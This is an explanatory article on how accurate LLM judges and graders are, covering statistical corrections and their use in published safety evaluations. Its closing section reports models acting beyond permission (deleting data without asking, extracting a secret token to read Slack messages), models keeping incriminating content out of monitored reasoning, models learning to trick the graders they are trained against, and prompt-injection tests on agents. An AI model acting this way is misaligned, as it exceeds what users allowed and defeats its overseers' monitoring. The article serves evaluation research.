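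In the fully automatic version, models also supplied the relevance labels. Its average was 0.32, closer to the human figure, so an evaluator who checked only the average would have chosen this version. But its ranking agreed less with the human ranking than any other version's did.

An answer can also have a high support score without being useful. The run with the highest support score ranked last of the 20 on nuggets, covering 6% of the vital ones.

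### Equal accuracy, different rates

Two judges with the same balanced accuracy can give very different estimates of how much text is unsupported. Godbole and Jia tested five judges on a collection of 11 datasets, which they divided into 14 parts. The best two, GPT-4 Turbo and a MiniCheck model with 7 billion parameters, had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%. But on 5 of the 14 parts, the claims that the two judges flagged overlapped by less than 50%.

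On one dataset of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 53% of the unsupported claims and accepted 68% of the supported ones. MiniCheck flagged about 68% and accepted about 53%. Suppose MiniCheck's figures were exactly 68% and 53%, and both judges checked a text in which 10% of the claims are unsupported.

GPT-4 Turbo: 0.53 × 10% + 0.32 × 90% ≈ 34% flagged

MiniCheck: 0.68 × 10% + 0.47 × 90% ≈ 49% flagged

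Both judges have a balanced accuracy of 60.5%, but their reported rates differ by 15 points, and both are several times the true rate.

The direction of the error also changes with the data. On the dialogue summaries, three of the judges reported too few unsupported claims and two reported too many, although all five had balanced accuracy between 68% and 72%. On another dataset, RAGTruth, the judges consistently reported too many. Evaluators therefore need human labels from each new kind of material to correct for the bias, as they do with relevance judges.

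Word overlap explains some of these errors. On summaries and long answers, the judges caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared many word pairs with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that used different words. They therefore overrate systems that copy sentences and change a detail, and underrate those that paraphrase accurately. Errors that vary between systems affect their order as well as their scores. On a set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the error rates of small models by 7.3 points and those of large ones by 0.8, which exaggerated the gap between them.

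Godbole and Jia also report that GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with human labels about whether two systems differed significantly for 26% of pairs, and MiniCheck for 20%. In these cases, the judge either found a significant difference that the human labels didn't show or missed one that they did. No judge reversed a significant difference. With at most six systems per dataset and few examples of each, some of these mismatches could be due to chance.

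### How the mix of items changes the score

Many accuracy figures depend on the share of test items that are unsupported. The table illustrates this for a judge with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity).

| | Half the items unsupported | 5% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Raw accuracy | 85% | 90% |
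| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 89% | 30% |
| F1 | 84% | 43% |

The judge is the same in both columns. A judge with an F1 of 84% on a balanced benchmark might still raise mostly false alarms in daily use.

Automated judges can agree on most claims yet differ widely in how many they call unsupported. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, collected 11,943 claims for which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 checked each claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. The judges agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of a sample of claims, and all three gave the same yes-or-no verdict on 87.7% of the full set. The share of claims they called unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge and the subject. GPT-5.2 flagged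 two to three times as many claims as the other two, mainly because it rejected claims that overstated what the video conveyed.

The 95% is Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the second annotator on 101 claims. The annotator agreed with its judgment on 46 of the 51 claims it had flagged and on all 50 it had accepted. In the full set, however, Gemini 3 Flash accepted about 95% of claims, so the 50 accepted claims represent more than 11,000.

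When a check of 50 items finds no mistakes, the true share of mistakes could still be as high as about 3/50, or 6%. If Gemini 3 Flash flags 5% of all claims, the unsupported share by this annotator's standard could be as low as

5% × 46/51 ≈ 4.5%

or as high as

4.5% + 95% × 6% ≈ 10%

So with 95% agreement, the true rate could still be twice the reported one. Checking a few hundred more accepted claims would narrow the range far more than checking more flagged ones.

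### Hard items and planted errors

The choice of items can change a judge's measured accuracy by 20 points or more. The table gives balanced accuracies from Tamber and colleagues for four judges that read whole summaries. The two language models used the same prompt. HHEM is Vectara's classifier.

| Judge | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 85% | 82% | 63% |
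| o3-mini | 83% | 83% | 76% | 63% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 80% | 79% | 79% | 56% |
| HHEM | 77% | 64% | 69% | 53% |

GPT-4o and HHEM were among the detectors whose disagreements decided which articles went into FaithBench, which partly explains their low scores on it. But o3-mini wasn't one of those detectors, and its score was also 20 points lower on FaithBench than on RAGTruth. The selected summaries seem to be hard for language models in general, or to have disputable labels. An average over all summaries would be higher, but less informative about the difficult cases for which people most want a reliable judge.

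Researchers can avoid some disputes over labels by planting errors themselves. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) had a model change one fact in the source passages for each question. For example, it changed a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote an answer from the altered passages. The same three models then checked the answers against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

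The judges' F1 ranged from 79.7% to 87.9% on 275 questions. They caught 85% of the answers that simply repeated the planted error, but only 67% of those that gave both the original and the planted version. Their false alarms may have been rarer than F1 indicates. A person reviewed 25 flagged answers that had avoided the planted error and found that 22 contained other real errors, two had a wrong label and one was unclear.

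All three models judged every answer, so Selvam and Ghosh could compare a model's verdict on its own answer with the other two models' verdicts on the same text. Models caught planted errors in their own answers 0.5 points less often than the other models did, with a margin of error from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. For clear factual errors, then, using the same model as writer and judge made little difference on average. This is reassuring given the favouritism found among relevance judges, but it doesn't rule out favouritism when errors are less obvious.

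A planted error usually contradicts the source outright, which makes it easier to label and probably easier to detect. In the video audit, only 4% to 19% of the claims a judge flagged were contradictions. Most of the others overstated the evidence or added details that weren't in it. Tests with planted contradictions are therefore weak evidence of how well judges detect the most common kinds of failure. In Selvam and Ghosh's study, more than half of the verdicts were on answers that contained the planted error. That share is far higher than in ordinary use, which raises F1.

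Stronger models released since that study may miss fewer planted errors. They still won't necessarily agree on what counts as overstatement, because GPT-5.2 and the other judges in the video audit seem to have differed mainly in strictness.

### What the judge compares the answer with

A short reference answer is easier to check against than a long source. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) had 54 language models grade 1,994 answers by comparing them with reference answers. Three trained experts graded the same answers, and the average kappa between pairs of experts was 0.80. The study put 27 models in its top tier, and the best model had a kappa of 0.81 with the experts.

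That is far above the 0.33 between GPT-4o and NIST's assessors, but the tasks are different. The judge had to decide whether two short texts give the same answer, not whether a passage supports everything in a sentence. Some of the answers came from models that had seen no documents, so many were probably plainly wrong and easy to grade. The experts had also passed a supervised trial of 350 tasks before they started. A model's place in the top tier is therefore weak evidence that it can judge grounding.

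The tier is also less precise than it looks. A model qualifies as "human-like" if its kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, but three experts make only three pairs, too few to measure that deviation well. Four models scored above the range, so they agreed with the experts unusually often. Han and colleagues note that this could indicate either better reliability or oversimplified judgments.

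At the other extreme, the source can be an hour of video. The judges in the audit received only text, so they would have marked a claim as unsupported if its evidence appeared only in an on-screen chart. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash direct access to the videos for 997 claims, about half of which the text-only check had marked as unsupported. The number of supported claims rose by about 125, so roughly a quarter of the apparent failures in that sample were due to evidence missing from the text.

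## Can the errors of a judge be corrected statistically?

Evaluators can correct a judge's estimate of a rate, such as the share of unsupported sentences, using human labels for a sample of the material. This corrects only the overall rate, not the individual verdicts. If the judge is weak, the corrected rate can be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone.

### The classical correction

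The oldest method comes from epidemiology. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the earlier formula for the reported rate, which simplifies to this, where p is the true rate:

reported rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

Solving for p gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

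The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the judge would raise if every sentence were supported. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to whether a sentence is supported.

If NIST's labels from the TREC 2024 support study are correct, GPT-4o's sensitivity to unsupported sentences was 0.395 and its specificity was 0.934, so J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is 0.329. The table applies the correction to three reported rates.

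| GPT-4o reports | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 18% | 35% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 6% | −2% |

The first row can't show that the method works, because GPT-4o's error rates come from the same sentences as the 18%, so the formula has to return the assessors' own figure of 35%. In the second row, the missed sentences and the false alarms happen to cancel out. In the third, the reported rate is lower than the 6.6% that GPT-4o would flag if every sentence were supported. Either the low figure is due to chance or the error rates don't apply to this material.

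The study's other 14 queries allow a rough test. GPT-4o flagged 19% of the sentences for those queries as unsupported. The formula corrects this to 38%, but the assessors called only 31% unsupported. The error rates may have differed on these queries. The assessors could also see GPT-4o's labels this time, which probably made them more lenient.

Published work also contains negative corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected the rates from a judge that checked whether recommended titles were in a catalog. For the MovieLens film catalog, it estimated the judge's specificity from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

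### What the correction costs in precision

Dividing by J also increases the uncertainty. If GPT-4o flags 18% of 1,000 sentences, the 95% margin of error is 2.4 percentage points. Dividing by J = 0.329 roughly triples it, to 7.2 points.

That assumes the judge's error rates are known exactly, but people have to estimate them from labeled examples. Let r be the reported rate on n sentences, and let the labeled sample contain m₁ unsupported and m₀ supported sentences. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

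[ r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Suppose people label 200 sentences, of which 70 are unsupported, and GPT-4o labels another 1,000. The corrected rate of unsupported sentences is 35%, plus or minus 16.5 points. The 200 human labels alone give 35%, plus or minus 6.6 points, so the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge in this case.

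The same paper works out when the corrected judge beats human labels alone, assuming an unlimited supply of judge labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and about 93% when it is 10%. None of the seven judges it tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, met this condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

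The correction widens the margin of error only slightly when the judge is accurate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different peer reviewers were similar. On 164 labeled pairs, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so dividing by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) widens the margin by 19%.

That paper's confidence intervals come from a bootstrap. Each of its 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers at random, with repeats, from the 82 in the study, drew new values for sensitivity and specificity, and applied the correction. The intervals cover the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole papers matters because comments on the same paper aren't independent. For the same reason, an evaluator using the TREC data should resample its 22 queries rather than its 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. My example above treats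 sentences as independent, so its margins are probably too narrow.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. (For averages, the method is the same as the "difference estimator" long used in surveys.) The judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample corrects the judge's overall rate:

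estimate = judge's rate on the large set + average of (human label − judge label) on the sample

Each label is 1 for an unsupported sentence and 0 for a supported one. If the large set has N sentences and the separate human-labeled sample has n,

variance = (variance of the judge's labels)/N + (variance of the differences)/n

Suppose a judge flags 12% of 10,000 sentences as unsupported. People label a random sample of 200 more and find 40 (20%) unsupported, while the judge flags 26 of the same 200 (13%). The judge's rate is 7 points too low on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole set is 12% + 7% = 19%.

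The margin of error depends on how often the judge and the people disagree. If, out of 200 sentences labelled by people, both flag 24, the people alone flag 16 and the judge alone flags 2, the differences between their labels have a variance of 18/200 − 0.07², or about 0.085. The 95% margin is then 4.1 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the 200 human labels alone. Getting the 4.1-point margin without a judge would take about 370 human labels.

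*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a poor judge makes the estimate less precise but doesn't invalidate it. This holds only if the judge is independent of the labels used to correct it. An evaluator who tries 42 wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that best matches 200 human labels can't safely use those labels again for the correction. The judge's errors will look smaller on those labels than they are in general, and the confidence interval will be too narrow.

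Plain prediction-powered inference can still do worse than human labels alone, because it always gives the judge full weight. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, chosen from the data:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

With λ = 1, the example gives 20% + (12% − 13%) = 19%, as before. With λ = 0, the judge has no effect and the estimate is 20%. The method sets λ near zero when the judge is weak.

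### The methods compared

The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for 200 human-labeled sentences and 1,000 that only the judge labels. The true rate is 35%. One judge has GPT-4o's error rates from TREC 2024, and the other has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95.

| Method | GPT-4o's error rates | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 16.5 | 5.4 |
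| Prediction-powered inference | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| PPI++ | 6.1 | 4.2 |

With PPI++, 1,000 labels from GPT-4o help about as much as 32 extra human labels, while 1,000 from the stronger judge help about as much as 300. The choice of judge matters more here than the choice between the two newer methods.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that with large samples, prediction-powered inference is always at least as precise as the Rogan-Gladen correction. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using a random 10% of the votes as the labeled sample. Their 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan-Gladen, 35 to 44 with plain prediction-powered inference and 27 to 30 with PPI++.

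An interval 76 points wide is almost useless for a percentage, so PPI++ was much better. But the comparison leaves out using no judge at all. The labeled samples contained only 41 to 49 votes, and the usual 90% interval from that many votes is at most about 26 points wide. So the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, seem to have added nothing, as expected from their J of between 0.14 and 0.46.

### Reusing old labels

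One advantage of the Rogan-Gladen correction is that it can handle a change in the true rate. Suppose an evaluator measures GPT-4o's errors on the TREC sentences, where 35% are unsupported, then applies the correction to new text where only 10% are. If GPT-4o's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags about 10% of the new text. Rogan-Gladen correctly returns 10%, while prediction-powered inference adds the 17-point gap between the true and flagged rates on the TREC sentences and returns 27%.

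*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan-Gladen for this reason, while Chen and colleagues prefer PPI++ for its precision. PPI++ is the better choice if people can label a random sample of the text under test, because random sampling makes the sample's true rate match that of the text. If the evaluator only has old labels, Rogan-Gladen is safer, but it still requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on the new text as on the old.

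### One system's labels may not fit another

That requirement often fails when the old labels come from a different system. Suppose systems A and B each have 20% unsupported sentences, and GPT-4o judges A with the error rates above. B paraphrases more, so GPT-4o wrongly flags 10% of its supported sentences instead of 6.6%. GPT-4o therefore flags 13% of A's sentences and 16% of B's. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 20% for A and 28% for B, which widens the false gap from 3 points to 8.

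If a judge ranks two systems in the wrong order, applying the same correction to both scores cannot fix the ranking. The correction subtracts the same number from each score and divides each by the same J, which widens the gap but leaves the order unchanged.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can go with real models. Gemma 3 12B answered biology questions correctly 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

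| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 | |
| Raw judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer look much more certain. Using separate labels for each model removed that false certainty, but Rogan-Gladen's interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ estimated the correct direction, but its estimate was about three times too large and its interval did not contain the true value.

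On mathematics questions, the judge's J was moderate for both models, and the difference in J wasn't statistically significant. The models were practically tied, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. So a similar J for two systems doesn't make it safe to share labels between them, especially when the systems perform similarly.

Godbole and Jia found the same problem with judges of grounding. They used the labels for one system's outputs to correct the error rates that a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck model estimated for five other systems, and repeated this with each system in turn. The table gives the average error in the estimated rates, in percentage points, on four parts of the RAGTruth dataset.

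| Material | No correction | Rogan-Gladen | Adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Texts based on Yelp data | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction made the estimates worse on three of the four datasets. It did worst when the labels came from the system with the fewest unsupported claims, because so few examples gave a poor estimate of what share of unsupported claims the judge catches. With those labels, the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries rose from 4.5 to 65.6 points.

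The last column uses a simpler method. MiniCheck gives each claim a score, and Godbole and Jia moved the cutoff until the share of flagged claims was as close as possible to the share humans flagged for the labeled system. This improved the estimates on all four datasets, probably because it doesn't divide by J and so doesn't magnify mistakes. But it relies on misses and false alarms canceling out, and they may not do so for a system with a very different true rate. Choosing the cutoff for the best balanced accuracy instead made the estimates worse on all four datasets.

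*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's error rates into the estimate, and one version allows different rates for different kinds of output. That version needs enough human labels for each kind.

Fiedler recommends that reports state whether and how a score was corrected, where the human labels came from and how many there were. They should also give the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J, with confidence intervals, and say which sources of uncertainty each interval covers. Comparisons should also include the difference in J between the two systems. If these figures look bad, researchers should weaken their claim rather than pick the method with the most favorable result.

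### Search and retrieval-augmented systems

*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I.* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) uses prediction-powered inference to evaluate search systems when the relevance labels come from a language model. Scores such as nDCG are computed for each query and then averaged, so the correction is the average difference, over the hand-judged queries, between a query's score under human labels and its score under the model's labels. A collection with 27 hand-judged queries therefore has a sample of 27, even if people read thousands of passages.

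ARES, a framework for testing RAG systems, also uses prediction-powered inference. It uses separate LLM judges for the retrieved passages and the answers, and corrects each judge's scores with a small set of human labels.

Scoring retrieval and answers separately can hide how one affects the other. Von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) model them together in *The RAT*. For each query, they record whether the search found all the necessary documents, whether the system declined to answer, and whether its answer was correct. They count the system's behavior as appropriate if it answers correctly after a successful search or declines after a failed one.

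Two systems with almost the same accuracy can behave very differently by this standard. With word-matching search on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two documents, Apertus 8B answered 31.8% of questions correctly and Qwen3.5 9B answered 32.6%. But Apertus behaved appropriately on only 15.2% of all the questions, compared with 53.5% for Qwen, mainly because Apertus rarely declined to answer when the search failed.

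The model is Bayesian, so it starts with a range of possible values for each rate and narrows that range as labels come in. It treats the judge's verdicts as noisy observations of the truth. The judge's error rates can differ across all six combinations of search result, refusal and correctness. For example, the judge may be more lenient about a wrong answer when the retrieved passages look relevant.

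This flexibility adds 18 parameters, and some combinations are very rare. With hybrid search on HotpotQA, for example, Apertus declined to answer after a successful search in only about one of every 1,000 queries. A few hundred human labels would probably include none of these cases, so the estimate of the judge's errors in such cases would depend almost entirely on the starting assumptions.

### How many labels can a judge save?

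With unlimited judge labels, the gain from PPI++ depends on r, the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. Each human label is then worth

1 / (1 − r²)

labels. For GPT-4o at TREC 2024, r² is about 0.17, so each human label does the work of 1.2. For the stronger judge in the earlier table, r² is 0.72 and each label does the work of 3.6.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

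To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. At best, the judge catches every wrong answer and all its errors are false alarms, so it flags 20% of answers and half of its flags are wrong. Then r² is 0.44, and each human label gives as much information as 1.8 labels would without the judge. If some of the judge's errors are missed wrong answers instead, the gain is smaller. In their experiments, Dorner and colleagues saved fewer labels than the theoretical limit allows.

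This is a problem for evaluating the newest models, since there may be no judge better than the model being tested. It may be less of a problem for grounding, because checking a sentence against a passage can be easier than writing a good answer. The judge's accuracy on whether sentences are supported could then be higher than the share of the system's sentences that are supported, and the limit wouldn't apply.

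*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas that evaluators can use to plan how many human labels they need, alongside the judge's, to detect a difference of a given size. If the judge's labels carry no information, the formulas reduce to the usual ones for human labels alone. Treating the judge's labels as human labels leads to samples that are too small.

### When there is no single true rate

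All of these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so an assessor's mistakes carry over into the corrected estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* explicitly assumes that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. Some of NIST's "no support" labels were plainly wrong, so the corrected 35% may be less accurate than it looks.

Legitimate disagreement is harder to deal with. Suppose careful people all accept 70 of 100 sentences and all reject 20, but disagree about the other 10 because the rule allows more than one reading. The corrected rejection rate would be 30% using labels from strict assessors and 20% using labels from lenient ones. With enough labels, each estimate could have a margin of one point, so neither interval would include the other estimate. More labels from the same people wouldn't help, because the interval covers only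 the uncertainty about those people's average verdict.

Guerdan and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. They argue that asking for a single label per item hides it, because people and models may choose differently among labels that they both find reasonable. They propose asking each person for every label they consider reasonable and comparing the judge with those sets. In the example, an evaluator could then report that 20% of the sentences are clearly unsupported and another 10% are open to dispute. This is more useful than a single figure of 20% or 30%, though collecting the extra labels takes more work.

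### Tests for replacing an annotator

Correction requires people to keep labeling samples. Some researchers instead test whether a judge can replace a human annotator. The best-known procedure is the alternative annotator test of Calderon and colleagues (2025), which needs at least three people to label the same small set of items.

The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the remaining people. The judge wins the comparison if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does at least as well as the person left out and the result is statistically significant. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people.

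This is stronger evidence than the "human-like" tier of Han and colleagues, because the test compares the judge with each person and accounts for chance. But both tests are easy to pass when people agree poorly with one another, as the crowd workers did in one of the grounding studies.

Neither test shows that the judge will report the right rate of unsupported sentences. Suppose 30 of 100 sentences are unsupported according to the consensus. A typical person misses 10 of them and wrongly flags 10 others, so that person also reports 30%. The judge misses 18 and wrongly flags 2, so it reports 14%. Both agree with the consensus on 80 sentences, so the judge could pass as a replacement for the person, but an evaluator who needs the rate would still have to correct it with human labels.

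## What does this mean for safety evaluations?

AI developers use LLM judges, which they often call graders, to test whether a model gives harmful or false answers. They publish many of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), such results help developers decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs.

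LLM judges can rank search systems well despite many wrong labels if their errors favour no system, average out over many queries and are small compared with the differences between systems. Safety evaluations often don't meet these conditions. They report absolute rates, often of rare events, and compare a model with a close predecessor. Developers may also have trained both models against similar graders.

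### Rare harms

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 0.5% are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Outputs | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 50 | 45 |
| Harmless | 9,950 | 199 |
| Total | 10,000 | 244 |

The judge flags 2.4% of outputs as harmful, nearly five times the true rate, and 82% of those flags are false alarms. A developer who had promised to keep the harm rate below 1% would hold back a model that meets the limit. Even a model with no harmful outputs would fail, because the judge would still flag 2% of what it produced.

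This judge also makes real progress hard to see. If the previous model's harm rate was 1%, the judge would have flagged 288 of its outputs. The reported rate would then have fallen by only 15%, even though the true rate had halved.

The usual statistical correction recovers the 0.5% harm rate if the specificity is exactly 98%. But if the developer estimated the specificity from 500 harmless outputs, of which the judge flagged ten, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 3.2%, and the corrected harm rate from zero to 1.8%.

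*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes this problem at MagicSchool, whose AI products handle millions of messages from teachers and students each month. At one point, only 0.6% of the judges' flags were correct. That share rose to 49% after the team changed some of the judge models, softened the grading rules and required repeated runs of a judge to agree before it raised a flag.

Requiring agreement can also make a judge miss more harmful outputs. Requiring three independent runs of the judge in the table to agree would cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to less than 0.001%, but would also cut the share of harmful outputs caught from 90% to 73% (0.9³). Runs of the same model aren't independent, so both effects would be smaller in practice. MagicSchool's judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures, but that is weak evidence that they would catch milder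 ones.

False alarms can't explain every published rate, though. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The grader judged 0.1% to 0.5% of gpt-5-thinking's answers unsafe, depending on the category. A grader with a 2% false-alarm rate would have reported about 2% or more, so this one's rate must be far lower on this material, perhaps because a plain refusal is easy to recognise. The grader could still miss unsafe answers. If it missed half of them, a reported 0.1% would mean a true rate of 0.2%. For the true rate to be 1%, it would have to miss 90%.

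### Many attempts at the same request

Some safety tests try each harmful request many times, and the model fails if the judge flags even one answer. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, its errors are independent, and a request counts as failed when any of 100 answers is flagged, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 87% of requests. With ten attempts per request, the figure would be 18%. To keep it at 5% with 100 attempts, the judge's false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%. Answers to the same request tend to resemble one another, so a judge's errors will probably cluster on certain requests and affect fewer than 87% of them.

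Developers do publish results of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the company Gray Swan in which attackers hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge with a 2% false-alarm rate would report at least one success in 26% of sets of 15 harmless attempts, which is almost the whole of Sol's figure. Astra's 8.5% implies a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.6% per attempt, if errors were independent and equally likely in every scenario. It may also be easier to establish whether an agent sent money or deleted files than whether a text is harmful.

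A simple remedy is to have a person read the flagged answer before the model fails the test.

### A model and its predecessor

Successive models often score almost the same on safety evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model gave harmless responses to single-turn requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. It also scored slightly lower on election integrity, though the difference was within the margin of error. The gaps among the leading runs at TREC were similarly small, and LLM judges gave little reliable information about the order of those runs.

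A large gap between two models can also mislead if the judge's error rates differ between them. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol and used an automated monitor to look for misaligned behavior. The monitor raised 34 severe flags for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for Sol (0.135%), for behavior such as deleting stored data without asking the user. That difference is too large to be due to chance, but differing error rates could still explain some of it.

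However, the monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe cases and only 42% of Astra's, these counts could arise with no change in behavior. Such a large drop seems unlikely, because OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions would be recognizable without the reasoning. Some of the flags are also clearly real. In one case, Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages without asking for permission.

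The absolute rate is less certain than the comparison. If people read 1,000 of Astra's unflagged tasks and found nothing severe, up to about 160 severe cases could still remain among the other unflagged tasks, almost five times as many as the monitor flagged. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, which is meant for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI reports that only false positives and synthetic tests of the monitor have ever triggered this level.

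Changing the grader can easily shift a model's score by more than the difference between two models. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical language models, used a different grader to re-score OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench, a test of health conversations. On the benchmark's Consensus version, its score was 6.4 points below the one OpenAI had published. The five models OpenAI compares in the Astra card are within half a point of each other on that version. The new grader gave higher scores than OpenAI's on two other versions, so subtracting a constant wouldn't make the scores comparable.

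### Models trained against graders

Developers also use graders during training, which creates the same circularity as when a search system contains its judge. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, and used the score as a reward in training. On a later test, gpt-5-main scored 0.052 and GPT-4o scored 0.145 (lower is better). If the same grader produced both the reward and the test score, the model may have learned to exploit some of the grader's errors as well as to behave better. The GPT-5 system card's section on sycophancy doesn't specify whether the graders were different. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere in the card that models in training may learn to "trick" fallible graders.

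OpenAI used an attacker model that had played no part in Astra's training to generate half the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests, and it built several alignment tests after training had ended. These precautions make it less likely that Astra learned the test questions, but it could still have learned to satisfy the grader. Ruling that out would require a grader or human reviewers with no role in training.

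### How OpenAI checked its factuality grader

OpenAI measured GPT-5's factual correctness with a grader that could search the web. The grader extracted claims from answers to prompts typical of ChatGPT use and marked the errors. People independently checked these claims, and their verdicts matched the grader's 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find more real errors than the people did.

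A chart that accompanies the card, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the resulting rates.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

The checked claims probably included extra flagged ones, in which case 75% isn't the rate at which people and the grader agree on ordinary answers. The grader flagged at most 12.9% of claims for any model. If the checked claims were a random sample from these answers, 25% disagreement would mean that people rejected at least 12% of claims that the grader accepted. That would fit poorly with OpenAI's conclusion that the grader found more errors than people did. The card's section on hallucinations doesn't describe the sample or give separate rates for misses and false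 alarms. The check also couldn't find errors in claims that the grader failed to extract.

The comparison between models is more reliable. The grader flagged only 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, so its false-alarm rate on them can't be much higher than that. False alarms at that rate can't explain the 12.7% flagged for o3, unless the grader wrongly flagged o3's claims much more often. In a second test, with o3 as the grader, gpt-5-thinking still made less than a fifth as many errors as o3. Any bias by o3 toward its own answers would have narrowed that gap. But if the grader in the first test missed half of all errors, gpt-5-thinking's true error rate could be as high as 9%, twice the published figure.

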